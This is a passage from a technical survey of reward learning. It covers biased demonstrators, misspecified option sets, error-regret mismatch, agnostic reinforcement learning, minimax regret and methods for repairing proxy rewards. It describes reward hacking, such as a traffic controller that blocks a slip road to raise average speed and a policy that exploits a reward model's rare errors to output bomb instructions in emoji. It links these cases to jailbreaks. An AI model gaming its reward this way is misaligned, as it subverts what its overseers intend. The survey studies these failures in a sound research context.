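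When the rewards in 7,000 small grid environments were known, the learner fitted the planner to those environments and then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. When no rewards were known, the learner first trained the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations.

The six demonstrators were simulated, one optimal and five biased. Two of the biased ones discounted hyperbolically; one failed to foresee temptation, and the other took detours to avoid it. Another looked only a few steps ahead. Of the remaining two, one was overconfident and the other underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each of the six also had a version that chose with Boltzmann noise. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner earned when it used the inferred rewards, averaged separately over the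 six demonstrators without noise and the six with it.

| The learner's human model | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 87% | 86% |
| Assumed to be optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% |
| Exact planning calculation instead of a network | 96% | 48% |
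| Learned with no starting point | 3% | 3% |

Learning the planner did no better than assuming optimality when the demonstrators made no random errors, but it also worked when they did. Shah and colleagues stress that the benefit of learning biases is much smaller than the loss from using a network, which only approximates good planning. This is fair for demonstrators who made no random errors. For those who did, the exact calculation did far worse than either learned planner, although an exact calculation that allowed for the right rate of random errors might have beaten all three.

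All of this also depends on people having the same biases across tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that earlier methods for learning how a person is suboptimal assume that the person's policy doesn't change over time.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) avoids the approximate planner by not learning a planner. One network turns a few examples of someone's behaviour into a summary of the task, and another uses the summary to predict the reward of any state. Both train on tasks with known rewards. The behaviour doesn't have to be an attempt at the task, so the method could in principle learn from gestures. With enough data and under standard assumptions, its predictions become as good as the behaviour allows. The method came close to the highest possible score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark.

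The guarantee requires people to behave in the same way during training and afterwards. An experimenter can tell people to move a block to a mark and then record how they do it, but nobody has a list of supermarket trips labelled with what each shopper really wanted. People may also pursue an assigned goal differently from one of their own.

A robot can also change the conditions under which people act. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot first collects demonstrations without guidance. It then directs the person's attention to features that the demonstrations left unclear and asks for more demonstrations. The learner assumes one reward function throughout, but estimates separately how reliably the person attended to each feature in the two rounds. If she starts keeping a cup away from a laptop only after the robot mentions the laptop, the robot can infer that she had overlooked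 the laptop, rather than that she didn't care about it. This too rests on a normative assumption, since she might be avoiding the laptop only because the robot brought it up.

### Being wrong about the options

People overlook whole options as well as features. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she hasn't noticed a cheaper, larger one. A robot that thinks she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

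The damage depends on which options the learner gets wrong. Suppose a commuter knows only two routes to work, which take 120 and 60 minutes, and takes the shorter one to save time. Her navigation app lists the 60-minute route and two faster ones that take 40 and 30 minutes, but not the 120-minute one. She chooses the slowest route on the app's list, so the app infers that she likes long drives. If the list also included the 120-minute route, a Boltzmann model fitted to her choice would suggest that she hardly minds how long she drives, which is still wrong but no longer the opposite of the truth.

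Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grid environments with patches of lava. The person demonstrated the best path on her own list, and the robot inferred her reward from its version of the list. The table gives the average regret relative to a robot that knew her true list, over 24 cases of each kind. A negative number means the error happened to help.

| The robot's list, compared with hers | Who has the best option on their list? | Average regret |
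|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of her options | Both | 0.04 |
| Includes extra options | Both | −0.04 |
| Leaves out some and includes extra ones | Both | −0.001 |
| Includes extra options | Only the robot | 0.23 |
| Leaves out some and includes extra ones | Only the robot | 2.06 |

The errors were nearly harmless on average when the best option was on both lists. Part of this result can be proved. If the person would make the same choice from either list, and the two lists are just as likely to be the other way round, the expected regret is zero because swapping them turns any loss into an equal gain. Individual cases can still go badly, and the gains and losses may not cancel out if a designer always errs in the same direction.

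The commuter's case, in the last row, is the dangerous one because the robot updates in exactly the wrong direction if every other option on its list is better than the one she chose. The size of the average regret is less certain because one case, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for half the total, and the median regret was zero for every kind of error.

Freedman and colleagues say that when a person has more than one option, this complete reversal can happen only if the robot leaves some of them out. Their own shopper had just one option, because she noticed only one packet. The robot's list left nothing out, but she still seemed to have chosen the worst option on it.

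They suggest giving the robot a long list of options. The average of −0.04 is too close to zero to show that extra options help. A better reason for the advice is that a long list is more likely to include the bad options that the person turned down, which stop the robot from reversing her preferences.

### Noticing that the model is wrong

If someone chooses an option that the robot thought she didn't have, the robot knows at once that its model is wrong, so Freedman and colleagues leave out this case. A Boltzmann model of her behaviour makes errors harder to detect because it gives every available action some probability.

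*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses β as the warning signal. The robot scores a movement by a weighted sum of known features and estimates the weights θ and β together. The total size of the weights is fixed, because doubling them and halving β would leave the predictions unchanged. If some θ explains the person's movements well, it gets a high β. If only low values of β fit, whatever the weights, her behaviour looks random under every hypothesis the robot has. The robot can then stop and ask, or keep its earlier beliefs.

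Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were the efficiency of the movement and the cup's distance from the table and from a laptop. When participants tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the right weights. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, a distance the robot had no feature for, β was low for all weights.

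The robot can also learn from a push while it is moving, though it then needs a faster estimate:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)].

Here u is the person's push, u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the dimension of the push, and λ is the weight the model gives to her effort. Suppose the only feature the robot knows is the cup's distance from the table, and she twists the robot's hand to straighten the cup. The twist also brings the cup a little closer to the table, but a much gentler push would have done that, so β̂ is low. A robot with a fixed β would treat the twist as a request to change the cup's height. Bobu and colleagues' robot mostly ignores it, so it avoids learning the wrong preference but leaves the cup crooked. In a test with 12 other participants, β̂ was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature they were correcting.

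β can be low even when no feature is missing. Participants who had to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula favoured moving it straight down. Their demonstrations therefore looked noisy, even though the robot had the right feature. The correct weights stood out only when all 12 demonstrations were combined.

A high β does not prove that the model is right either. When the participants started from a different position, some paths that avoided their bodies also avoided the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that people cared about the laptop. Other participants took paths that avoided their bodies but not the laptop, which lowered its confidence. Bobu and colleagues expect such mistakes to become more common as the hypothesis space grows, because a richer space can explain almost any single input.

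Testing the model's predictions in new environments doesn't solve the problem either. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the planner learned with no starting point predicted the actions of all twelve demonstrators best, even after the researchers moved the walls. It was right 69% of the time on average, against 60% for the planner learned from known rewards. Yet its inferred rewards earned only 3% of the maximum. The exact planning calculation predicted only 25% of the actions of demonstrators without noise, but its inferred rewards earned 96%. The researchers knew this only because they had written the demonstrators' reward functions themselves. With real people, they would have had only the prediction scores and would have picked the wrong learner.

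## Does a small error in the learned reward mean a small loss?

A reward function that is nearly right on the learner's data can still lead to a very bad policy, because the policy may favour actions that hardly appear in that data.

Suppose a developer trains a reward model to score a chatbot's answers to the question of how to build a bomb. The model scores every answer correctly except those written in one odd style, with emoji instead of spaces between words.

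| Answer | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses and offers other help | 60% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Refuses curtly | 30% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gives instructions in plain English | 9.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Gives instructions with emoji | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The average error is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, which would be very low in a test on similar data. But a policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the emoji answer, and so loses 0.99 compared with the best policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), the source of the emoji example, calls this an error-regret mismatch.

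The STARC distance, which ignores how common each answer is, would reveal the problem, since this reward model is 0.51 from the true reward. But calculating the distance requires knowing the true reward of every answer, including answers missing from the data.

### Coverage

How much an average error matters depends on how well the data cover the policies. Let D(s, a) be the share of the data in which someone takes action a in state s, and let D^π(s, a) be the same share when policy π is acting. Let R be the true reward function, R̂ the learned one, π\* the best policy for R and π̂ the best policy for R̂. For a single decision, the regret of π̂ is

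Σ (D^π\* − D^π̂) · R
≤ Σ (D^π\* − D^π̂) · (R − R̂)
≤ Σ |D^π\* − D^π̂| · |R − R̂|
≤ C · Σ D · |R − R̂|,

where the sums run over all states and actions. The first inequality holds because π̂ does at least as well as π\* on the learned reward, so subtracting the difference can't lower the total. In the last line, C is the largest ratio of D^π to D for either policy. Neither policy's share exceeds C · D, so the difference between them doesn't either. The regret is therefore at most C times the average error. For a sequence of decisions with discount factor γ, later steps count for less in D^π and the bound is divided by 1 − γ.

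In the example, the policy always gives the emoji answer, which makes up 0.1% of the answers in the data, so C is 1,000. The average error is 0.001, so the bound on the loss is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, and the actual loss is 0.99. If all four answers had been equally common in the data, C would have been 4, and the same average error could have caused a loss of at most 0.004.

Data from someone who behaves well are not enough for this bound. They cover π\*, but C also depends on π̂, which the developer doesn't know until training is over. The data therefore have to cover every policy the optimiser might choose, unless the learner is pessimistic about whatever the data leave out.

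### When a low error is enough

Fluri and colleagues call a data distribution safe, for a tolerated error ε and a regret limit L, if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to a regret below L. They divide the average error by the range of the true reward, and the regret by the difference in return between the best and worst policies, so that regret lies between 0 and 1.

Fluri and colleagues prove that if the data include every action in every state, a small enough ε always makes the distribution safe. The coverage bound shows how small. No policy's share can exceed 1, so C is at most 1 divided by the smallest share in the data, and it is enough that

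ε < (1 − γ) · (range of J / range of R) · (smallest share in the data) · L,

where J is a policy's total discounted reward. Their published condition is stricter by a factor of √2, and they show that it can't be relaxed by more than that.

The first two factors multiply to 1 for the chatbot. To keep its regret below 10%, the average error would have to be below 0.0001, about a tenth of its previous value. With a million combinations of prompt and answer, the rarest can't make up more than a millionth of the data, so the error would have to be below one ten-millionth. Fluri and colleagues conclude that reaching the required error could take infeasibly long in most realistic problems.

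If the developer fixes ε in advance, many data distributions are unsafe. Suppose some policy has a regret of at least L, and the actions it takes make up less than a share ε of the data. A learned reward function could give each of those actions the highest true reward and match the true reward function everywhere else. The policy would then earn the maximum reward at every step, so it would be optimal under the learned reward function. The average error would still be below ε, because the two functions differ only on those actions.

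Sometimes no data distribution is safe. Suppose there are 1/ε bad policies, no two of which ever take the same action in the same state. Their shares of the data can't add up to more than 1, so at least one of them has a share of ε or less. For ε = 0.001, a thousand harmful styles of answer are enough to make every data distribution unsafe. Fluri and colleagues think this is not unusual for chatbots, since one could write a harmful answer in many languages and formats.

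When there is no penalty for departing from a reference policy, they also give an exact test for safety, which consists of a set of linear inequalities. For the chatbot and a regret limit of 50%, these can be worked out by hand. A reward model can make a harmful answer look best by overrating it, by underrating the refusals, or by doing some of each. The distribution is safe if, for each of the two harmful answers,

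0.99 · D(harmful) > 0.99ε,
0.70 · D(harmful) + 0.29 · D(helpful refusal) > 0.99ε,
0.99 · D(helpful refusal) + 0.70 · D(curt refusal) > 0.99ε.

So the data must contain enough refusals and enough of each harmful answer. In the table, the first inequality fails for the emoji answer once ε reaches 0.001. But the coefficients come from the true rewards, which the developer doesn't know. Fluri and colleagues accept that this limits the test to theory and toy examples.

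### Staying close to a reference policy

The usual Kullback-Leibler penalty for moving away from a reference policy (the model before this stage of training) offers some protection. With a penalty of strength λ, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the reference policy) · exp(learned reward / λ).

If the learned rewards of any two answers differ by at most 1, no answer becomes more than e^(1/λ) times as likely as under the reference policy. The penalty therefore also limits the ratio C when the data come from that policy. The limit is about 7.4 for λ = 0.5 but about 22,000 for λ = 0.1.

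In the example, even λ = 0.1 works well, because the helpful refusal has almost as high a learned reward as the emoji answer and starts out 600 times as likely. The probability of the emoji answer rises only from 0.1% to 0.18%, and the mean true reward rises from 0.80 to 0.98. More generally, Fluri and colleagues prove that if the data include every action and the reference policy leaves room for improvement under the penalty, a small enough error in the learned reward guarantees that the new policy has less regret than the reference policy.

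The penalty gives much less protection if the learned reward can be wrong by more than 1. The table shows how high the learned reward for the emoji answer would have to be for the chatbot to give that answer 99% of the time, still with λ = 0.1.

| Share of emoji answers in the data | Learned reward needed | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 2.1 | 0.0021 |
| One in a million | 2.8 | 0.0000028 |
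| One in a billion | 3.5 | 0.0000000035 |

Making the answer a million times rarer adds only 1.4 to the required reward but divides the error's weight by a million. Errors in the learned reward are therefore easiest to miss on rare answers, with or without the penalty.

Fluri and colleagues prove that a small error in the learned reward can still lead to a large loss in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They measure the reward model's error by how well it predicts people's choices, but the arithmetic is similar because the error in predicted choices is never larger than the error in the reward difference. The data distribution is unsafe if, for every prompt, there is a bad answer that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. They expect this to hold for real language models, which give nearly all possible answers a tiny probability.

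### How much do the worst cases explain?

Fluri and colleagues suggest that error-regret mismatch may help explain why jailbreaks are so hard to eliminate. But under their definition, a distribution is unsafe if even one bad reward model fits it, however unlikely training is to produce that model. They note that deep learning often does better than the worst case, leave open how far their theorems explain failures in practice, and describe their results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

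This caution seems right. A network that has learned to penalise bomb-making instructions in ten languages will probably penalise them in an eleventh. But an optimiser searches for answers that the reward model overrates, so even unlikely errors can matter. If there were 10,000 harmful styles and the model had an independent 0.1% chance of overrating each, it would have a more than 99.99% chance of overrating at least one. Real errors are not independent, and we can't tell from the theorems how often an optimiser finds such an error.

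The theorems are also only indirectly related to jailbreaks. They concern average regret over a fixed distribution of prompts, whereas a jailbreak usually relies on an unusual prompt that a user has searched for. A chatbot could have very little regret on average and still fail on a prompt that almost nobody uses.

### Why the two-stage learner avoids the problem

Bhatia and colleagues' two-stage learner estimates utilities on a sample of situations and then picks the best rule. It does not need the data to cover its eventual choices, because it queries every decision in each sampled situation, including decisions that people rarely make. Its guarantee also depends on the largest error in these estimates instead of the average, so a large error counts even if it is rare. In the chatbot example, the learner would have queried the emoji answer directly and found that it was bad.

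The guarantee also covers the situations, since the learner draws them from the same distribution that will be used to score its rule. It no longer applies if that distribution later changes.

This is easy when a phone can only ring or stay silent, but impossible for a chatbot that could give any of billions of answers, unless the decision class is small. The learner only has to ask about decisions that some rule in the class would make, so with 1,000 rules it needs to consider at most 1,000 answers to a prompt.

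The two-stage learner also relies on its decisions not affecting which situations arise. Even the phone doesn't quite meet this condition. If it silences a call from the clinic, the clinic will probably call again, so calls sampled from a phone that always rings may not represent the calls it would receive under a different rule.

### When decisions affect later situations

Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, studies what a learner can guarantee in such sequential problems without assuming that its class contains an optimal policy. An episode lasts H steps, with A actions available at each, and the total reward lies between 0 and 1. From a class Π, the learner must find a policy π̂ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

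V(π̂) ≥ max{V(π) : π in Π} − ε,

where V is the expected total reward. This is the same goal as a low excess risk, but the learner sees the reward at every step and doesn't have to infer anyone's utility.

Even so, the problem can be much harder than ordinary agnostic learning, where the same sample of situations can be used to test all the rules, and the sample size needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules N. In a sequential problem, an episode provides little information about a policy that would have acted differently at the first step, because that policy would then have met different situations.

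The learner could test each policy separately, which takes a number of episodes proportional to N. Or it could act at random and use the episodes that happen to match a given policy, but with two actions and 20 steps, only about one episode in a million does. It could also explore every state, if there are few enough of them. Li explains that in the worst case, no method does much better than the best of these three, and the number of samples grows with

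min{A^H, N, number of states × A} / ε².

Many policy classes are easier than this. *Spanning capacity* measures how hard a class is. It is the largest number of different state-action pairs that the policies in the class can reach at any one step of any deterministic environment. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) interprets it as the size of the largest needle-in-a-haystack search that the learner could face. If only one of the reachable pairs earns a reward, and each episode visits one of them, the learner may have to try them all.

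For example, suppose each policy takes action 0 everywhere except in one state, where it takes action 1. There may be thousands of such policies. But in an environment without randomness, always taking action 0 leads through only H states, and any other policy can leave that path only once. The spanning capacity is therefore H + 1.

A policy class that looks simple can have a much larger spanning capacity. Suppose every state has a number, and each policy takes action 1 if the number is above its own threshold. Threshold rules are among the easiest to learn in ordinary classification, but if each action determines the next number, as in a binary search, H steps can separate 2^H policies. For H = 20, the reward could be at any of about a million endpoints. Linear policies have the same problem, even with only two features.

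### Access to the environment

How far spanning capacity determines the number of samples depends on what the learner is allowed to do. Li first considers a learner with a simulator that can start from any state and try any action. If S is the spanning capacity, such a learner needs at least a constant times

S · ln(1/δ) / ε²

samples in the worst case, and a constant times

H · S · ln(N/δ) / ε²

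is enough. For infinite classes, a measure of richness similar to the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension can replace the logarithm of N.

Li gets the upper bound by modifying an algorithm by Kearns, Mansour and Ng. The learner draws a starting state and samples one outcome for each action that some policy in the class would take there. It repeats this in each resulting state until it has a tree that shows what every policy would have done. It then builds more trees and picks the policy with the highest average reward across them. Like the two-stage learner, it tries every decision that might matter in each sampled situation.

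Suppose there are two actions, 20 steps and 1,000 policies, each with one exceptional state. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same number as for the phone's 1,000 rules, so 2,120 trees are enough for an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence. Each tree takes at most 20 × 21 = 420 samples, so all of them take at most about 890,000. Running 2,120 separate episodes for each policy would take about 42 million steps in total.

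This algorithm works with a weaker simulator that can return only to states the learner has already visited. Without any simulator, the learner has to start every episode from the beginning. If the environment has no randomness, the learner can still get back to an earlier state by repeating its actions. Otherwise, it may never reach the same state twice.

Li proves that a moderate spanning capacity is not enough without a simulator. In his example, each episode gives the learner one of 2^(2H) combination locks, and it must work out which policy opens some of them. The learner almost always faces a new lock, whereas a simulator would let it keep returning to the same one. For a suitable policy class and large H, the spanning capacity is at most 2^(a · √H · log H), but the learner needs at least 2^(b · H) episodes to come within 2^(−√H) of the best policy, where a and b are positive constants.

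An additional condition, which Li calls the sunflower property, makes learning feasible again. It requires a small core of K policies and, for each policy in the class, a set of at most D special states. Between special states, the policy must act like one of the core policies. The learner can then use the same episodes to evaluate many policies, and start separate exploration at the special states that policies often reach. The number of episodes it needs is polynomial in K, D and the spanning capacity. For the policies with one exceptional state each, K = H + 1 and D = 1 are enough.

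Learning can be hard even when some data distribution covers every policy well, because the learner may be unable to find that distribution. Li uses "coverability" to mean the smallest coverage ratio that any data distribution could achieve for a given class and environment. He constructs problems with a coverability of only 2 in which even a learner with the full simulator needs a number of samples exponential in H.

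Even if the learner can start episodes from such a distribution, it may still need an impractical number of samples without further assumptions about the policy class. For environments in which a few hidden states produce all the observations, Li obtains an efficient algorithm by also letting the learner return to earlier states.

Help from an expert depends on whether the learner could imitate the expert. Suppose that for any state and action, the expert can report the total reward she would expect to earn if she took over after that action. If her own policy is in the class, the learner can match her to within ε in about

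H² · ln(N/δ) / ε²

episodes, up to a constant, and A times as many questions. The spanning capacity no longer matters. If her policy is outside the class, Li sketches a proof that the number of samples or questions may again have to grow in proportion to the spanning capacity.

The reason is that an expert judges an action by what she could achieve after it, which may be more than the learner could. A climber might truthfully rate two routes as equally good because she can manage the cliff at the end of one of them, but her rating doesn't help a walker who has to avoid the cliff. In Li's example, the expert can earn the full reward after any of the early actions, so she gives the same answer about each. The policies in the learner's class can't do what she does at the last step, and only one of the early actions suits them.

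### Adding an unknown utility

All of Li's algorithms observe rewards. A learner that doesn't know the utility function has to get the same information from a person. Wang and colleagues' interface can supply rewards from comparisons, but its guarantee requires the true reward function to belong to a known class. A learner that asks only about what it has already observed in the environment can't need fewer samples than one that sees the rewards, because the second learner could work out the person's answers for itself.

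In principle, the learner could combine the two agnostic approaches. It could grow its trees without seeing any rewards, then treat each tree as a situation and each course of action through it as a decision. The person would then compare lists of whole courses of action. The two-stage argument and its bound on the excess risk still apply, because each policy's average utility over the trees is an unbiased estimate of its expected utility.

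However, the learner would have to estimate up to 44,520 utilities, because there are 2,120 trees with up to 21 courses of action in each. Comptron is designed for two options per situation, so it would need to be extended. The person would also have to judge long sequences of events that never happened, and the learner would still need a simulator to grow the trees.

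## Can a learner hedge over the utilities it cannot rule out?

Most methods for learning a reward function produce a single estimate, even when many reward functions fit the evidence. A learner can instead keep every reward function it can't rule out and look for a decision that does tolerably well under each of them. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic learner and the minimax learner for k-comparisons both work this way. How cautious such a learner is depends on how it defines poor performance.

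### Lowest reward or largest regret

Suppose a woman goes away for the summer and leaves a robot in charge of her garden. Her past instructions fit both a reward function that favors a lawn and one that favors a meadow. A meadow takes years to establish, so she would get little out of it this summer whatever the robot did.

| Action | Reward if she wants a lawn | Reward if she wants a meadow | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
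|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mow everything | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Mow a path | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Leave the grass | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The maximin rule picks the action whose lowest reward is highest, so the robot leaves the grass. Minimax regret compares each action with the best one for the same candidate. Leaving the grass could cost her 0.7, while mowing a path costs at most 0.2, so the robot mows a path. If C is the set of candidates and J_R(π) is the expected total reward of policy π under reward function R, the two rules are

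maximin: choose π to maximise min over R in C of J_R(π),
minimax regret: choose π to minimise max over R in C of [max over π′ of J_R(π′) − J_R(π)].

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies minimax regret to sequential problems. It credits the rule to Savage, who suggested but did not endorse it, and describes it as a game against an adversary who picks the reward function after seeing the policy. A Bayesian learner would average over the candidate reward functions, which does not limit the loss under any particular one.

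Maximin has a serious problem when the robot infers the rewards from a person's choices. Adding 0.5 to all three rewards in the meadow column would not change any choice she makes between the three actions, so the robot can't tell from her choices whether to add it. Yet adding it would change the maximin choice to mowing a path. It would not change the minimax regret choice, because regret is the difference between two rewards in the same column, so the 0.5 cancels.

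Minimax regret does depend on the units, however. If the meadow rewards were ten times as large, it would also favor leaving the grass. Adding an option can also change the robot's choice, even if the robot doesn't take that option. Suppose the robot could sow wild flowers, worth 1.0 to her if she wants a meadow and nothing if she wants a lawn. The maximum regret would then be 0.8 for mowing a path and 0.7 for leaving the grass, so the robot would leave the grass and sow nothing.

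Minimax regret is also harder to compute than the table suggests. In a sequential problem, one of the main tasks is to find every policy that is optimal for some candidate reward function (Oh 2012, *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*). Oh's algorithm uses the geometry of the reward functions to do this orders of magnitude faster.

### A reward function known to be wrong

A developer often has to give an optimiser a single reward function, even when many fit the feedback. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that the best choice may be a function that the feedback rules out.

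In their framework, each piece of feedback consists of some data and an assumption that links the data to the true reward, such as "this driver behaves optimally". The reward functions that satisfy all the assumptions form the feasible set. The developer also has an application in mind, and d(r̂; r) measures the error from using r̂ in that application when the true reward function is r. For planning, d(r̂; r) is the regret under r of a policy that is optimal for r̂. (If several policies are optimal for r̂, it is the regret of the worst.) Lazzati and Metelli recommend the r̂ that minimises

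max over r in the feasible set of d(r̂; r).

Geometers call this point the Chebyshev centre of the set. Nothing requires it to be a member of the set.

Their example has three actions and two feasible reward functions, (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5). An optimiser that receives the first takes action 1, which loses 1 if the second is true. If it receives the second, it takes action 2 and may lose just as much. But if it receives (0, 0, 1), it takes action 3 and loses only 0.5 in either case. This makes (0, 0, 1) the safest choice, even though the developer knows it isn't the true reward function. The average of the two candidates wouldn't guarantee this smaller loss, because it gives every action 0.5 and the optimiser might pick any of them.

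For planning, this applies minimax regret indirectly, because the developer chooses a policy by choosing the reward function that leads to it. Someone who could program action 3 directly wouldn't need to choose a reward function. The framework also covers other applications, such as prediction. Suppose a driver who is late does 100 km/h where the limit is 50. When he isn't late, he might still do 100, or he might keep to 50. Predicting 75 km/h gives the smallest worst-case error, although he wouldn't drive at that speed in either case. This depends entirely on how one measures the error. If a prediction were useful only when it was within 10 km/h of his actual speed, 75 would be useless in both cases.

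If d behaves like an ordinary distance, the robust choice reduces the worst-case error by at most half compared with picking a feasible reward function arbitrarily. The gain can be much larger in planning. Suppose the learner knows only that a certain policy is optimal. The feasible set then includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, and Ng and Russell noticed that this function makes every policy optimal. An optimiser that receives it may therefore choose the worst policy available. If the optimiser instead receives a reward function for which only the known policy is optimal, it will choose that policy and lose nothing.

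Lazzati and Metelli also give efficient algorithms for estimating which of two policies a person would prefer, and by how much. The algorithms find the largest and smallest differences in value that the feasible set allows, and report the midpoint. In a small simulation with six pieces of feedback, the difference could lie anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint was 0.20, which had the same sign as the true difference of 0.39, but the error bound was 0.82, so the feedback had not settled which policy was better.

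All of this requires the true reward function to be in the feasible set. In the example with three actions, suppose the true reward function is (1, 0.9, 0). Action 3 then loses 1, whereas optimising either reward function in the feasible set would have lost at most 0.1. Lazzati and Metelli point out that a stricter assumption about the data shrinks the feasible set, and with it the error the developer can calculate, but increases the risk of an error that nobody can calculate. A developer who chose the assumption with the lowest calculated error would therefore tend to choose one that was too strict.

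### Voting candidates out

A learner can build its set of candidate reward functions by asking a person questions and discarding every function that is inconsistent with an answer. If the person answers even one question wrongly, the learner permanently discards the true reward function.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, avoid this by putting the questions in batches. Each round has three steps:

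1. The learner draws a sample of reward functions from its current set.
2. It looks for pairs of recorded behaviours that the sample disagrees about, and asks the person which of each pair is better.
3. Each candidate gets a vote for every answer it agrees with, and the learner keeps the candidates that have enough votes.

To survive a batch of N questions, a candidate reward function needs at least (1 − γ)N votes, rounded down, where γ is the share of wrong answers the designer wants to tolerate. With ten questions and γ = 0.2, it needs eight. The true reward function loses a vote only when the person answers wrongly, so it survives if no batch contains more than two wrong answers.

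This limit applies to every batch, which is much stricter than limiting the average. If each answer independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, about 32% of batches contain three or more wrong answers. The true reward function then has only a 2% chance of surviving ten batches. A larger batch of 100 questions and a wider margin of γ = 0.3 reduce the chance of losing the true reward function to about 0.6% per batch. But γ has to stay below one half. Otherwise, for every candidate, either it or its exact reversal survives each batch, and the learner may never find out which is right.

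The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because it says only that the true reward function stays in the set. A learner that never discarded anything could promise the same. Xie and colleagues bound the number of questions only for a person who always answers correctly. To predict a share 1 − ε of her answers with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner then needs at most a constant times

ζ · [d · ln ζ + ln(ln(1/ε)/δ)] · ln(1/ε)

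questions. Here d is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of the reward model. The disagreement coefficient ζ measures how quickly the share of questions in dispute shrinks as the remaining candidates get closer to the truth, and a small ζ means that it shrinks quickly. Reducing the error from 10% to 1% roughly doubles the number of questions, whereas with randomly chosen questions it would take about ten times as many. For some problems ζ is so large that this advantage disappears. And accurate predictions still don't guarantee a good policy.

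Xie and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. A program answered according to a known reward function but gave some false answers. They compared the method with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same kind of data. The table gives the average score on three tasks (balancing a pole, walking and standing up) as a share of the same planner's score with the true reward function.

| False answers | Bradley-Terry | Batch cutting |
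|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 85% |
| 10% | 66% | 85% |
| 20% | 53% | 80% |
| 30% | 40% | 71% |

Batch cutting also did better on three harder tasks, two with a robot hand and one with a four-legged robot.

These differences are large, but the conditions favoured batch cutting. The designers set γ to the actual share of false answers, which they wouldn't know with a real person. In one test with 20% false answers, γ = 0.3 did about as well as γ = 0.2, while γ = 0 did much worse, so it is probably better to guess too high. The designers also flipped a random selection of answers in each batch. If they flipped the same number each time, no batch had enough false answers to remove the true reward function. They gave the Bradley-Terry model a fixed reliability and set it highest for the pole, where the model's score fell furthest. A version that allowed for a constant share of random mistakes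 might have done better.

If the true reward function is not in the set, every candidate will conflict with some correct answers. With γ = 0, the learner may end up with no candidates at all, which at least shows that something is wrong. With a larger γ, a candidate that is wrong about a few questions can survive because the learner attributes its errors to the person. This may be good enough if some candidate is nearly right. However, the learner deliberately asks about behaviours that its candidates disagree on, so a nearly right candidate may be wrong much more often on these questions than on ordinary ones.

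Xie and colleagues start with every setting of a neural network's weights, so the initial set is very large. The set still excludes any reward that depends on something the network doesn't receive as input, such as the mood of the person answering.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

People can often write down a reward function that is nearly right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from such a proxy and learn a correction g, so that

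repaired reward(s, a, s′) = proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

for each move from state s to state s′ by action a. In one of their test problems, a program controls some of the cars on a motorway and the proxy is the average speed. The program learns to block the slip road, because the traffic moves faster when nobody can join it.

The method needs a reference policy to find such flaws. This policy can be mediocre, and here it imitates human drivers. The method trains a new policy on the current reward function, people compare its behaviour with the reference policy's, and the method uses their preferences to update g. These steps then repeat. People prefer the traffic that cars can join, so g lowers the reward for blocking the slip road.

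A comparison like this doesn't show whether the proxy overrates one behaviour or underrates the other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect overrating, because optimising the proxy favours behaviour that it overrates. They fit g to the comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry loss and add two penalties. One keeps g near zero where the proxy ranks a pair correctly. Where the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the other keeps g near zero on the preferred behaviour, so that g mostly lowers the reward of the rejected one. Both penalties fade over time in case that expectation is wrong.

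They prove two kinds of guarantee. If the total reward is linear in known features and people answer as Bradley-Terry predicts, the total regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm for this result keeps a set of all the policies that could still be optimal. When comparisons with the reference policy wouldn't be informative enough, it compares the two policies in the set whose features differ most in directions that the data leave uncertain. This is intractable for complex rewards, so they leave it out of the experiments.

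The simpler version guarantees instead that, with unlimited data, the final policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that people judge behaviour by its regret and never make mistakes, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues admit is a strong assumption for their experiments. Those experiments used a program that compared total rewards and sometimes made mistakes, so neither theorem quite covers them.

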